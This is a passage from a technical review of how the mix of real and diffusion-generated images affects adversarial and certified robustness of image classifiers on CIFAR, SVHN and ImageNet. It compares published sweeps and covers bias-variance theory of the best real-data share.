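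Comparing the two ImageNet generators is fairer, because both used outside data and supplied labels by class. EDM's images gave 4.64 points more robust accuracy than DDPM's, with half the batch size and half the number of epochs. This is good evidence that the newer generator's images were more useful, though the two teams' other training settings differed. The real share fell from 0.3 to 0.2 between these recipes, as it did on SVHN, but only the DeepMind value is supported by a published sweep.

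Images from the first EDM helped far less on TinyImageNet than EDM images did on CIFAR-100, although CIFAR-100 has just as few photographs per class. This may be because larger images are harder to generate and 200 classes are harder to cover than 100. The CIFAR-100 pool was also filtered, while the TinyImageNet pool kept every malformed image. A real share of 0.4 would be sensible with such a pool, and a sweep might have favoured an even larger one. On the full ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues made 80% of each batch real.

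## Classifiers with certified robustness

The best share of real images in the recipes above could result from adversarial training itself. Certified training is a useful check because it also aims at robustness but some of its methods use no attacks.

Sehwag and colleagues obtained their certified result, a proof that no allowed change can alter the prediction, by adding random noise. Most of the networks in this section provide such a proof through their design, which limits how quickly their output can change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain the rule. A network is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose its score for the predicted class exceeds the next-highest score by a margin m. Then no change with an overall size below

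$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the prediction. For L = 1 and a limit of 36/255, a margin of 0.2 is enough. (If the limit applies to each colour value separately, 2 replaces √2.) The network computes the margin in a single pass, and training rewards large margins, with no need for PGD.

The Lipschitz constant L of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so designers usually keep each layer's constant at 1 or below. LOT does this with weight matrices that preserve the length of their input. In the ℓ∞-dist Net, each unit outputs the largest absolute difference between a coordinate of its input and the matching coordinate of a learned vector, so the output can't change by more than the largest change in any input coordinate.

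Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly and can certify at the chosen limit. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound.

### A sweep that levels off

Altstidl and colleagues trained four kinds of Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 with Wang and colleagues' EDM images. They kept each epoch at 50,000 images, as Wang and colleagues had, and used 30% real images by default, based on a preliminary experiment.

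They varied the share of generated images for two networks: the ℓ∞-dist Net, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, and LOT-S, the smallest of three LOT networks, with an overall limit of 36/255. Clean accuracy levelled off at 60% generated images and certified accuracy at 70%, a real share of 0.3. For both networks, training on generated images alone gave higher clean and certified accuracy than training on real images alone.

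The sweep appears as a plot, but the main results give figures for two of the shares. With real images only, the ℓ∞-dist Net had 34.25% certified accuracy after 800 epochs, and LOT-S had 63.45% after 200. At a real share of 0.3, with a pool of 1 million, the two models reached 36.98% and 65.81%. Longer training widened these gaps to at most 3.5 points for the ℓ∞-dist Net and 3.9 for LOT-S.

If accuracy stays level beyond 70% generated images, real images add nothing once generated ones fill most of the batch, and any real share from 0 to 0.3 would work equally well. A fall in accuracy would mean that real images supply something the generated ones lack. The 2023 version of the paper describes only a levelling off. The 2024 conference version, *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues), compares the curves with those from adversarial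 training and describes the drop beyond 70% as "not as pronounced", which leaves room for a small drop.

A small drop would be hard to detect. The 2024 plot covers a wide range, from the ℓ∞-dist Net's certified accuracy, in the thirties, to LOT-S's clean accuracy, near 80%. The team trained each configuration once and estimates that small adjustments, even a different random seed, can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point.

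### A sweep with a peak

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) reported results from a similar sweep in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*. They used a larger Lipschitz network, adding eight dense layers because Lipschitz networks tend to underfit. They trained an EDM on each dataset's training set and discarded the fifth of the generated images that an ordinary classifier scored lowest. The table gives certified accuracy at an overall limit of 36/255.

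| Real to generated images | Real share (α) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 1 | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.5 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1:2 | 0.33 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1:3 | 0.25 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| 0:1 | 0 | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Removing the real images here lowers accuracy by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100. Both drops are well above the variation that Altstidl and colleagues describe, and close to the 2.30 points that DeepMind's adversarially trained network lost without real images. Real images can therefore help even when training involves no attacks.

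The exact position of the peak is less certain. Accuracy was still rising as the share of real images fell to 0.25, the smallest mixed share in the table, so 0.1 or 0.2 might have done better. The batch size may also have varied, since the team reports it only for the final recipe, which used 256 real and 768 generated images per batch. If the other runs also used 256 real images and varied only the number of generated ones, the 1:3 runs processed twice as many images per step as the 1:1 runs, which could account for some of the improvement.

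The two sweeps may agree more than they seem to. When trained without real images, Hu and colleagues' network lost 30% of its total gain on CIFAR-10 and 23% on CIFAR-100, and DeepMind's network lost 37%. Altstidl and colleagues' two networks gained only 2.4 to 3.9 points in total from a pool of 1 million images, so a proportional loss would be about 0.5 to 1.4 points. That is roughly the size of the variation between runs, and the curve would look almost flat on their plot.

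Changing the share of generated images also mattered more here than improving their quality. Going from 1:1 to 1:3 added 1.6 points on both datasets. At 1:1, replacing an older diffusion model (FID 3.27 on CIFAR-10) with EDM (FID 1.79) added 0.5 or 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 or 0.9 on CIFAR-100, depending on whether the team filtered the images. Filtering added at most 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 but over a point on CIFAR-100, where the generator more often produces an image of the wrong class. The filter's classifier had been pretrained on 940 million other photographs, so filtering brought in some outside knowledge.

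### Why a Lipschitz network might need fewer real images

Hu and colleagues think generated images help because they are easier to classify. They noticed that training accuracy rose faster on generated images than on real ones. A Lipschitz network has limited capacity, and in their view it uses much of it to memorise outliers and images near the boundary between classes. Adding easy images reduces the proportion of hard ones, which leaves more capacity for learning a boundary with wide margins.

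This explanation accounts for the rise from α = 1 to 0.25, but on its own it implies that generated images alone would be best. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop at α = 0 to overfitting, which is a little surprising because they describe the network as prone to underfitting. The network may instead have learned features peculiar to EDM images, as DeepMind's network apparently did with BigGAN images. Testing it on new EDM images would help settle this, because if it had learned such features, it would do much better on them than on photographs.

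A recent theorem suggests another reason why Lipschitz networks might work well without real images. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) studies two-class classifiers trained only on synthetic data. If some real images lie outside what the generator can produce, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic images and almost always wrong on those real ones. This can happen even when the real and synthetic images are extremely close, because the classifier can switch its answer abruptly in the gap between them. A Lipschitz limit rules out abrupt switches. If the true class probabilities also change smoothly, the extra error on real images is bounded by the chance that a real image lies too far from the synthetic ones.

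They also built the bad case in practice, using 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs to produce a classifier whose error was at most 0.5% on the generated images but 99.25% on the real ones. Networks they trained in the ordinary way did much better, and those with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real ones too. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not predict how much accuracy a normal network loses without real images.

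The perturbation limits in these experiments are also very small compared with the differences between photographs. An overall change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, is about two-thirds of one colour level per value. Two pictures of a cat differ by far more, so a certificate for a generated cat gives almost no information about a real one. The theorem may partly explain why training on generated images carries over to real ones, but Hu and colleagues' results show that classifiers with a Lipschitz limit still need real images.

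### Pools of 1, 5 and 10 million images

Altstidl and colleagues also tested whether more generated images help when the share of real images is fixed at 0.3. They did not filter any of the pools. The table shows results from the longest training runs for six of their networks. SortNet, like the ℓ∞-dist Net, is certified against changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, while LOT and GloroNet are certified against an overall change of up to 36/255.

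| Network | Epochs | Clean, real only | Clean, 1 million | Certified, real only | Certified, 1 million | Certified, 5 million | Certified, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 1,600 | 57.19% | 62.02% | 34.00% | 37.53% | 37.20% | 37.03% |
| SortNet, with dropout | 6,000 | 53.36% | 52.41% | 39.05% | 40.70% | 40.23% | 40.65% |
| SortNet, no dropout | 6,000 | 54.81% | 54.72% | 36.50% | 41.76% | 41.52% | 41.78% |
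| LOT-S | 600 | 76.75% | 80.36% | 63.81% | 67.75% | 68.00% | 68.07% |
| LOT-L | 600 | 76.62% | 81.24% | 64.39% | 68.93% | 69.05% | 69.03% |
| GloroNet-L | 2,400 | 79.33% | 80.20% | 65.21% | 68.05% | 68.12% | 68.11% |

Every network gained certified accuracy from generated images, but enlarging the pool beyond 1 million images made little difference. Across all 27 combinations of network and training length in the paper's main CIFAR-10 results, certified accuracy fell by an average of 0.07 points when the pool grew from 1 million to 5 million images, and rose by 0.03 points when it grew from 1 million to 10 million. In Wang and colleagues' adversarial training with the same share of generated images, the corresponding gains were 0.70 and 0.84 points.

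Over 1,600 epochs at this share, the ℓ∞-dist Net trained on each real image 480 times, whatever the pool size. It trained on each generated image 56 times with the smallest pool (1 million images) and about 6 times with the largest (10 million). The extra repetition evidently did no harm, so there is little reason to expect the best share for these networks to change between those pool sizes, though the team did not repeat the sweep for each pool.

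Altstidl and colleagues link the gains to the generalisation gap, the difference between clean accuracy on the training set and on the test set. Networks whose gap shrank most when generated images were added also tended to gain the most certified accuracy. For example, SortNet trained on only real images did better with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting. With generated images, it did better without dropout, which suggests that the added images were already limiting overfitting.

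Generated images did not improve the certified accuracy of one method, MTL-IBP, which certifies a network by calculating, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take under any allowed change to the input. In an appendix to the 2024 version, Altstidl and colleagues report that its certified accuracy fell from 35.08% with no generated images to 32.04% with 100,000 and zero with 5 million, while clean accuracy rose from 53.69% to 94.60%. (Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the table's caption has the two measures swapped.) They conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data. But clean accuracy near 95% is typical of ordinary training, so the part of training that produces robustness had evidently stopped working. A training setting that depends on the pool size seems a more likely cause than the images themselves.

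### Certified recipes since 2023

Later work on certified networks has mostly adopted Hu and colleagues' mixture without retesting it. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same 1:3 ratio on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Generated images raised the network's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 40.2% to 49.1% on CIFAR-100.

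With equal numbers of real and generated images in each batch (α = 0.5), certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 37.6% to 40.7%. The real share was larger than on CIFAR-10 (α = 0.25) partly because ImageNet is a larger dataset. It has over a million photographs, and the team generated only 2 million more images, so each real image counts less than twice as much as a generated one. On CIFAR-10, with a pool of 4 million generated images, each real image counts about 27 times as much.

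Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used the 2023 team's generated images and training recipe, so their real share was presumably 0.25 too. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.2% to 79.2% for their network with 256 million parameters, and one with 512 million reached 81.7%. They added generated images because, with real images alone, enlarging the network had begun to raise clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy, which they identify as robust overfitting. Altstidl and colleagues had seen almost no robust overfitting in their networks, whose certified accuracy at the end of training was always within half a percentage point of its best.

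## Why real images still help when generated ones outnumber them

A WRN-28-10 trained on a million DDPM images was more robust than one trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, but one trained on a mixture of the two was more robust than either. It isn't obvious why the photographs helped, since the generator had learned only from them. The generator may make errors that remain however many images it produces. The photographs may also help because their labels are correct, or because they include rare kinds of image that the generator leaves out.

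### Sampling noise and the generator's own error

Estimating an average is the simplest problem of this kind. Suppose a researcher wants the mean of some quantity over all possible photographs of trucks, and single photographs vary around that mean with standard deviation σ. The average of n real samples then has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The researcher also has m generated samples with the same spread, but centred a distance b from the true mean. This distance is the generator's bias. With weight α on the real average and 1 − α on the generated one, the expected squared error is

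$$E(\alpha) = \alpha^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2\Big(b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\Big)$$

No term combines the two errors, because the model assumes they are independent. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight on the real data:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{b^2 + \sigma^2/m}{b^2 + \sigma^2/m + \sigma^2/n}$$

As the number of generated images grows, σ²/m approaches zero but the squared bias b² stays the same. The best weight on the real images therefore falls towards b²/(b² + σ²/n), which is above zero whenever the generator is biased.

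With σ = 1, n = 50,000 and b² = 0.00001, the best weight on real data is 0.355 with a million generated samples and 0.333 with an unlimited number. This value of b² is illustrative, not measured from any diffusion model. Halving it lowers the weights to 0.231 and 0.2. In this model, then, improving the generator changes the best weight much more than adding generated samples beyond a million does.

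| Weight on real data (α) | Expected squared error (millionths), m = 1 million |
|---|---|
| 1 (real only) | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.355 (best) | 7.1 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.048 (in proportion) | 10.0 |
| 0 (generated only) | 11.0 |

The ranking is the same as DeepMind's with DDPM. Any weight from 0.2 to 0.5 gives an error within about 10% of the lowest, so finding the best weight would require very precise measurements.

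*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) makes the same calculation for many averages at once. Its surrogate data can be any cheaper substitute for real data, including generated samples. At the best weight, the error is α* times the error from real data alone, so the mixture always has a lower error, even if the surrogate data is badly wrong. The paper traces this to Stein's paradox, the finding that someone estimating three or more means at once can reduce the total error on average by pulling the estimates a little towards an arbitrary point, provided the amount is well chosen. This may be part of why DeepMind's coloured blurs helped slightly when they filled a fifth of each batch.

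For trained models, Jain and colleagues propose a scaling law. Write R* for the lowest achievable test error, H for the extra error after training on real data alone, and G for the extra error after training on surrogate data alone. G∞ is the value of G with unlimited surrogate data. In terms of the real share, the law is

$$R(\alpha) \approx R^* + (1-\alpha)^2 G_\infty + \Big[(1-\alpha)^2 (G-G_\infty)^{1/\beta} + \alpha^2 H^{1/\beta}\Big]^{\beta}$$

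where β describes how fast the error falls as data is added (it is unrelated to the β in TRADES). They tested the law on several datasets, averaging ten runs per setting. In one test they trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as the surrogate data, although the two datasets share no images or classes. The law predicted the test error of the mixtures well. None of these tests involved adversarial training.

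### Checking the curve against published sweeps

If β = 1, the law reduces to R* + (1 − α)²G + α²H, which is a parabola in α. This makes it possible to estimate the best share from three accuracies. DeepMind's WRN-28-10 lost 2.30 points of robust accuracy with DDPM images alone and 6.29 points with real images alone, compared with its best mixture. A parabola with those end points has its best share at

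$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{6.29/2.30}} \approx 0.38$$

At DeepMind's usual share of 0.3, the parabola is only 0.1 points below its peak, so the estimate is compatible with their choice.

Hu and colleagues' sweep with Lipschitz networks is a better test because it covers five real shares. A parabola through their CIFAR-10 results at shares of 0, 0.5 and 1 predicts 77.1% certified accuracy at one third and 77.0% at one quarter. They measured 77.1% and 78.1%. On CIFAR-100, the same procedure predicts 49.4% at both shares, and they measured 49.2% and 50.1%. On both datasets, the parabola is accurate at one third but about a percentage point too low at one quarter. The quarter-real runs used larger batches, which could explain the gap, or the true curve may not be a parabola.

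### Weighting and distance in adversarial training

*Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) extends the argument to adversarial training, using linear and logistic regression. It splits the excess error under attack into a part caused by wrong pseudo-labels and a part caused by unrealistic inputs. The second part again consists of a squared bias and a variance, and extra samples remove only the variance.

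Instead of α, they use a weight w on each generated sample relative to a real one, so the real share is n/(n + wm). At α = 0.3 with a million generated images and 50,000 real ones, w is about 0.12. If the generator or the labels are imperfect, the best w should be below 1. They also prove that a larger pool always helps if w is set to its best value. The proof lowers w as m rises to keep wm, and therefore the real share, constant. The bias then stays the same while the variance falls, and choosing a new w can only improve the result.

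The weighting was tested on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and cars, with 1,000 labelled images. Half the extra images were other airplanes and cars, and the other half came from the remaining eight classes, standing in for the output of a poor generator. The table shows average robust accuracy over ten runs.

| Extra images | Equal weight (w = 1) | Best fixed weight | Weight adjusted during training |
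|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78.5% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| 2,000 | 76.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| 4,000 | 81.7% | 84.3% | 84.1% |
| 18,000 | 86.2% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

With the best fixed weight, accuracy rose with each increase in the number of extra images. But with equal weights, 2,000 extra images did no better than 200 and perhaps worse, though the standard error on the 76.1% is 1.7 points. The algorithm in the last column estimates the bias from the difference in average loss between the two sources, and sets w in the first fifth of training. It did as well as searching over fixed weights, which is slow because differences between weights appeared only after about 75% of the training epochs.

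The results support the bias explanation, but the extra images here were separate photographs. This matters because a diffusion model's output depends on the photographs it was trained on.

Sehwag and colleagues approach the generator's error through distance. They define a classifier's average robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest one that the classifier gets wrong. They compare the real and generated images of each class by their Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change that would turn one collection into the other. Writing W for the average of this distance over the classes, they prove that, for any classifier h,

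$$\big|\,\text{Rob}(h,\text{generated}) - \text{Rob}(h,\text{real})\,\big| \le W$$

Each real image can be paired with a generated one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Any change that fools the classifier on the generated image also gives a way to fool it on the real one, by first moving to the generated image and then making the change. That first move adds an average distance of W.

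A further theorem shows that if a fraction p of the training distribution is real, the limit falls from W to (1 − p)W. Sehwag and colleagues remark that p is usually very small, because generated images far outnumber real ones, so including the real images should have little effect on the limit. But their own recipe gives real images 40% of the loss weight, so p is effectively 0.4 and the limit falls by 40%.

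The theorem alone would make p = 1 the best choice, because the limit there is zero. But it does not account for robust overfitting to the 50,000 photographs, which counts against p = 1. It also assumes that the real part of the mixture is the full distribution of real images, when in practice it is a fixed sample.

The limit can be far above the actual loss in robustness. The paper shows how to construct, for any given classifier, a generated distribution that reaches the limit, but it leaves open whether some training method would do much better on average. In a test of the theorem on ten artificial classes of random points in 128 dimensions, where the distance is easy to compute, the difference in robustness stayed below the limit.

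The same trade-off appears in *Beyond Real Data*, which treats generated data as a regulariser that steadies a model by pulling it towards a fixed answer. The paper's upper limit on test error falls and then rises as generated data gets more weight. If the generated and real distributions are identical, however, the limit is lowest with generated data alone. For a type of regression in which every sample counts equally, the best amount of generated data grows with the number of real samples raised to a power between 0.75 and 0.78. Doubling the real data therefore raises the best amount of generated data by only about 70%, so the best share of real data rises slowly as more real data is added.

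### The generator learned from the same photographs

The calculation for the mean assumes that the generator's errors are unrelated to the errors in the real sample. Jain and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but it is false for these recipes because DDPM and EDM were trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs that fill the real part of each batch. If those photographs include too many red trucks, the generator will probably produce too many as well.

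In the extreme case, the generator reproduces the average of the real sample and adds some distortion. Mixing in generated images can't correct an error in that average, because they share the same error. It only adds the distortion, so the best weight on real data is 1, however many images are generated.

To cover the cases in between, write V<sub>r</sub> for the squared error of the real average, V<sub>g</sub> for that of the generated average, and C for the covariance of the two errors, which measures how far they go together. The best weight becomes

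$$\alpha^* = \frac{V_g - C}{V_r + V_g - 2C}$$

With C = 0 this is the earlier formula. In the extreme case above, C equals V<sub>r</sub> and the best weight on real data is 1. But shared errors can also favour generated data. In the numerical example, V<sub>r</sub> is 20 millionths and V<sub>g</sub> is 11 millionths. If C rises from 0 to 5 millionths, the best weight on real data falls from 0.355 to 0.286, and at 10 millionths it falls to 0.091. Shared errors shift the weight towards the more accurate source because the other source then adds less information.

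A sweep over α can't show how much error the two sources share, because the curve is a parabola with or without a covariance term. The fits to the DeepMind and Hu results would therefore look the same either way.

Generated images can therefore help only through what the generator adds when it fills in the space between its training examples. Xing and colleagues give an example where this works, with inputs from a Gaussian distribution in which each coordinate is related mostly to its neighbours, as nearby pixels are. A generator designed to use this structure can ignore chance correlations between distant coordinates in the sample, so it represents the distribution more accurately than the sample does. There is no simple way to use the same structure in adversarial training on the original sample. With enough coordinates, the error from the generator is negligible compared with the error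 from the labels, even though the generator was trained only on the original sample.

A diffusion model may do something similar for photographs, for example by favouring smooth edges and consistent lighting and by combining parts of different training images. DeepMind's nearest-neighbour test fits this idea, since DDPM images were about as likely to be closest to a test image as to a training image. But nobody has expressed the assumptions built into a diffusion model in a form that gives a value for C, so the theory can't yet predict whether the best share is 0.3 or some other number.

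More recent theory allows for a generator that depends on earlier data. In *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025), a regression model fitted in one round supplies the synthetic answers for the next. The best mixing weight does not consistently rise or fall as the model gets larger relative to the data, so a rule such as "larger models need fewer real samples" would be unreliable even in this simple setting.

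### Correct labels

Judging by the labelling classifier's test accuracy, about 4.3% of the labels in a fully generated batch of DeepMind's DDPM images were wrong. At α = 0.3 the share of wrong labels falls to 3.0%, because the real images have correct labels. Generating more samples does not remove these errors, since a classifier that mistakes a certain kind of deer for a horse will do so in a pool of any size. In the calculation for the mean, such mistakes would be part of b.

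Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, isolate this effect by drawing real and synthetic inputs from the same distribution and varying only the rule that produces the labels. If a model trains on a random mixture with a fixed synthetic share, its error levels off at a floor that more data does not lower. The floor is proportional to the square of the synthetic share times the squared difference between the two rules. With 70% synthetic data, it is 0.49 times what it would be with synthetic data alone, the same factor of (1 − α)² as before.

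Li and Zou also find that training on synthetic data first and real data afterwards avoids the floor. The recipes for robust image classifiers mix the two throughout training. It is unclear whether switching to this order would help them, because Li and Zou assume that training uses each sample once. A final stage on 50,000 photographs would have to repeat them many times, which could bring back robust overfitting.

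Wrong labels probably do less harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Xing and colleagues explain why using linear regression. In ordinary training, the model's weights and the true weights play symmetrical roles in the loss, so the new model reproduces the labelling model, including its errors, and even unlimited pseudo-labelled inputs bring no improvement. In adversarial training, the attack depends on the new model's weights, and the loss is less sensitive to label errors.

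Unlabelled inputs are also useful in themselves. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance Σ and the best ordinary weights are θ₀, the best robust weights have the form

$$\theta_\epsilon = (I + c_\epsilon \Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

where I is the identity matrix and c<sub>ε</sub> is a positive number that depends on the attack. A robust model therefore has to know how the inputs vary, and unlabelled samples supply that information even when their labels are poor.

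Later work suggests that the gain does not require real data in the final stage. *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (2023) fits an ordinary model to labelled data, uses it to label new inputs, and trains the robust model on those inputs alone. In simulations, this beat adversarial training on the labelled data when there were many more dimensions than labelled samples. *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) extends the analysis to two-layer neural networks.

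Experiments on images also indicate that label errors are only a small part of why real images help. With the airplane and car photographs, Xing and colleagues found that extra images with pseudo-labels helped as much as the same number with true labels. Carmon and colleagues had also seen little difference with web images. The PORT team's labelling classifier was 99.0% accurate and made less than a quarter as many mistakes as DeepMind's, yet the best weight on real images was 0.4. If label errors were the main reason to include real images, that weight should have been lower, though the PORT loss depends more on labels than TRADES does.

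### DeepMind's conditions for replacing real images

Gowal and colleagues asked what it would take for training on generated images alone to give the same robustness as training on the true distribution. They name four properties:

- **Accurate labels:** the labelling classifier is right about every realistic image.
- **A matching distribution:** the generator produces every kind of realistic image exactly as often as it really occurs.
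- **No conflicting labels:** the generator never produces an altered version of a realistic image, within the perturbation limit, that the labelling classifier gets wrong.
- **Coverage:** the generator has some chance of producing images in every region of the space of realistic images.

For a network of limited capacity, generated images can replace real ones in training if their labels are accurate and their distribution matches that of real images, because the two training problems are then the same. For a network of unlimited capacity, the distributions need not match. It is enough that the labels are accurate, there are no conflicts, and the generated images cover every region where real ones occur. The network can then fit every generated image and its surroundings perfectly, which makes it robust on real images too.

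The result for unlimited capacity explains why even random images could work in principle. Rebuffi and colleagues had given an earlier version of these conditions in an appendix headed "Randomness is Enough". By October the heading had become "Randomness might be enough". This fits the evidence better, because real networks have limited capacity and the coloured blurs did harm when they filled more than half of each batch.

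To test the role of capacity, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN images as if they were the real data. They trained networks of different sizes on a mixture of 99% blurs and 1% BigGAN images, varied how many of the ten classes the 1% included, and tested the networks on new BigGAN images. Accuracy rose with the number of classes, and it rose much more for large networks. With all ten classes present, the WRN-70-16's accuracy was 17.37 points higher than the ResNet-18's. Evidently, a large network could learn a lot from a small share of realistic images, while a small one used too much of its capacity on the blurs.

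Their ImageNet results support the same conclusion. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, adding 5 million DDPM images raised a ResNet-152's robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30%, and a smaller ResNet-50's only from 42.57% to 42.75%. Both gains are small enough that chance could explain much of the difference between them.

The same paper uses these conditions to interpret α. A batch with a real share of α is equivalent to a batch from a single, improved generator. This generator returns a photograph from the training set with its true label with probability α, and otherwise returns a generated image with a pseudo-label. Raising α makes the labels more accurate and brings the training distribution closer to the true one, but it also lowers complementarity.

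This account describes the trade-off but gives no formula for the best α. Complementarity isn't one of the four properties, and the paper does not express the harm from losing it in the same units as the gains. Adding the training photographs improves the distribution's coverage only in regions that contain one. A kind of image missing from both the generator's output and the 50,000 photographs is still missing at every value of α.

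### Rare images

Suppose CIFAR-10 contains ten photographs of an unusual kind of truck, and the generator never produces one like them. If batches are drawn in proportion to the data, with a million generated images, those photographs appear about 190 times over 400 epochs. If real images are fixed at 30% of each batch (α = 0.3), the ten photographs appear about 1,200 times. A larger generated pool could not replace this extra training, because it would still contain no such trucks.

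The evidence that real images help by filling gaps in coverage is indirect. By DeepMind's coverage measure, real training images covered slightly more of the test set than DDPM images did, and much more than BigGAN images. Mixing in real images also helped much more with BigGAN than with DDPM, as expected if they fill gaps, but BigGAN images differ from photographs in other ways that real images could also correct. The experiment with missing classes shows that gaps can be very harmful, though a missing class is a much larger gap than a missing kind of truck.

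A filter like the one Wang and colleagues used for their pool of 1 million could widen the gaps. They did not test whether real images become more valuable after filtering, which they could have done by comparing filtered and unfiltered pools, each with and without real images.

### What the experiments have separated

DeepMind's tests on new generated images help separate sampling noise from the generator's error. A network trained on a million DDPM images scored 5.74 points better on new DDPM images than on real ones. Too small a training pool would lower both scores, so it can't explain the gap. Either the network must have learned patterns that hold less well in photographs, or DDPM images must be easier to classify.

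The same classifier presumably labeled both the fresh DDPM images and the training pool. If so, a network that had learned that classifier's mistakes would lose accuracy on photographs but not on generated images. The 5.74 points would therefore combine errors in the images with errors in the labels.

Real images can help even when no classifier has mislabelled the generated ones. Wang and colleagues used no labelling classifier in their main experiments, and a mixture with 30% real images still beat generated images alone. Hu and colleagues, who also used EDM images, lost certified accuracy when they removed the real ones. Other label errors may still contribute, because some generated images don't match the class requested from the diffusion model.

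No published experiment shows whether real images help because they include rare images that the generator misses or because they offset a more general mismatch, such as slightly wrong textures in every generated image. DeepMind gained 2.30 points by adding real images to DDPM ones, which is a net 230 of the 10,000 test images. If most of those 230 were far from anything in the DDPM pool, rare images would be the likely reason. Neither DeepMind nor Wang and colleagues report which test images they were.

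For a more direct test, researchers could sort the 50,000 photographs by distance to the nearest generated image, then train one classifier with the closest half as its real images and another with the farthest half. If real images mainly restore rare cases, the farthest half should help more. If they mainly correct a mismatch that affects every generated image, the two halves should help about equally.

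## How the best share depends on generator quality and sample count

If real images make up for a generator's errors, a better generator should need fewer of them in each batch. A larger pool of generated images should also lower the best share of real images, up to a point. No team designed its experiments to test these ideas, but the published results allow a rough comparison.

### The cases side by side

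"Not swept" in the table marks a share that a team used without publishing results for other shares. Gains are in percentage points of robust accuracy, except in the last two rows, where they are in percentage points of certified accuracy.

| Dataset | Generator | FID | Generated pool | Shares tried | Best or chosen share | Gain over real only | Gain over generated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
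| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 1 million | 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | BigGAN | 13.78 | 1 million | 0 to 1 | not stated | 1.55 | 12.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 1 million | 0 to 1 | not stated | 3.73 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | DDPM (DeepMind) | 3.15 | 1 million | 0 to 1 | 0.3 (inferred) | 6.29 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDPM (PORT) | 3.17 | 10 million | ten loss weights | 0.4 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
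| CIFAR-10 | EDM | 1.82 | 1 million, filtered | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 8.98 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | EDM | 1.82 | 5 million | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 9.88 | – |
| SVHN | DDPM | 4.89 | 1 million | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 4.07 | – |
| SVHN | EDM | 1.39 | 1 million | not swept | 0.2 | 5.02 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | DDPM (PORT) | – | – | five loss weights | 0.15 to 0.4 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | EDM | 2.09 | 1 million, filtered | not swept | 0.3 | 6.9 | – |
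| TinyImageNet | DDPM trained on ImageNet | – | 1 million | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 5.10 | – |
| TinyImageNet | EDM | – | 1 million | not swept | 0.4 | 1.84 | – |
| TinyImageNet | EDM trained on ImageNet | – | 1 million | not swept | 0.2 | 9.74 | – |
| ImageNet | DDPM | – | 5 million | not swept | 0.8 | 0.86 | – |
| CIFAR-10, certified | EDM | 1.79 | – | 0, 0.25, 0.33, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, certified | EDM | – | – | 0, 0.25, 0.33, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 11.1 | 2.5 |

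The PORT gains on CIFAR-10 are approximate, because the runs differ in more than the mixture.

### Generator quality

The best real share tends to be larger when the generated images are worse. It was 0.8 with DeepMind's coloured blurs and 0.2 to 0.4 with DDPM and EDM images, but this pattern depends heavily on the blurs. Among generators with an FID below 5, the best real share from a published sweep is always between 0.2 and 0.4 and has little relation to FID. On CIFAR-10, it stayed at 0.3 when EDM replaced DDPM. On SVHN, it fell from 0.4 to 0.2, but nobody has published a sweep to support the 0.2.

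The figure of 0.8 for the blurs may also be a little high. Gowal and colleagues found gains at every share from 0.5 to 0.9 and losses below 0.5. If accuracy follows a parabola, as the simple model of bias and variance implies, the peak is midway between the two shares where accuracy equals the real-only level. Those shares are 1 and just below 0.5, which puts the peak at 0.7 to 0.75, still about twice the best share for DDPM.

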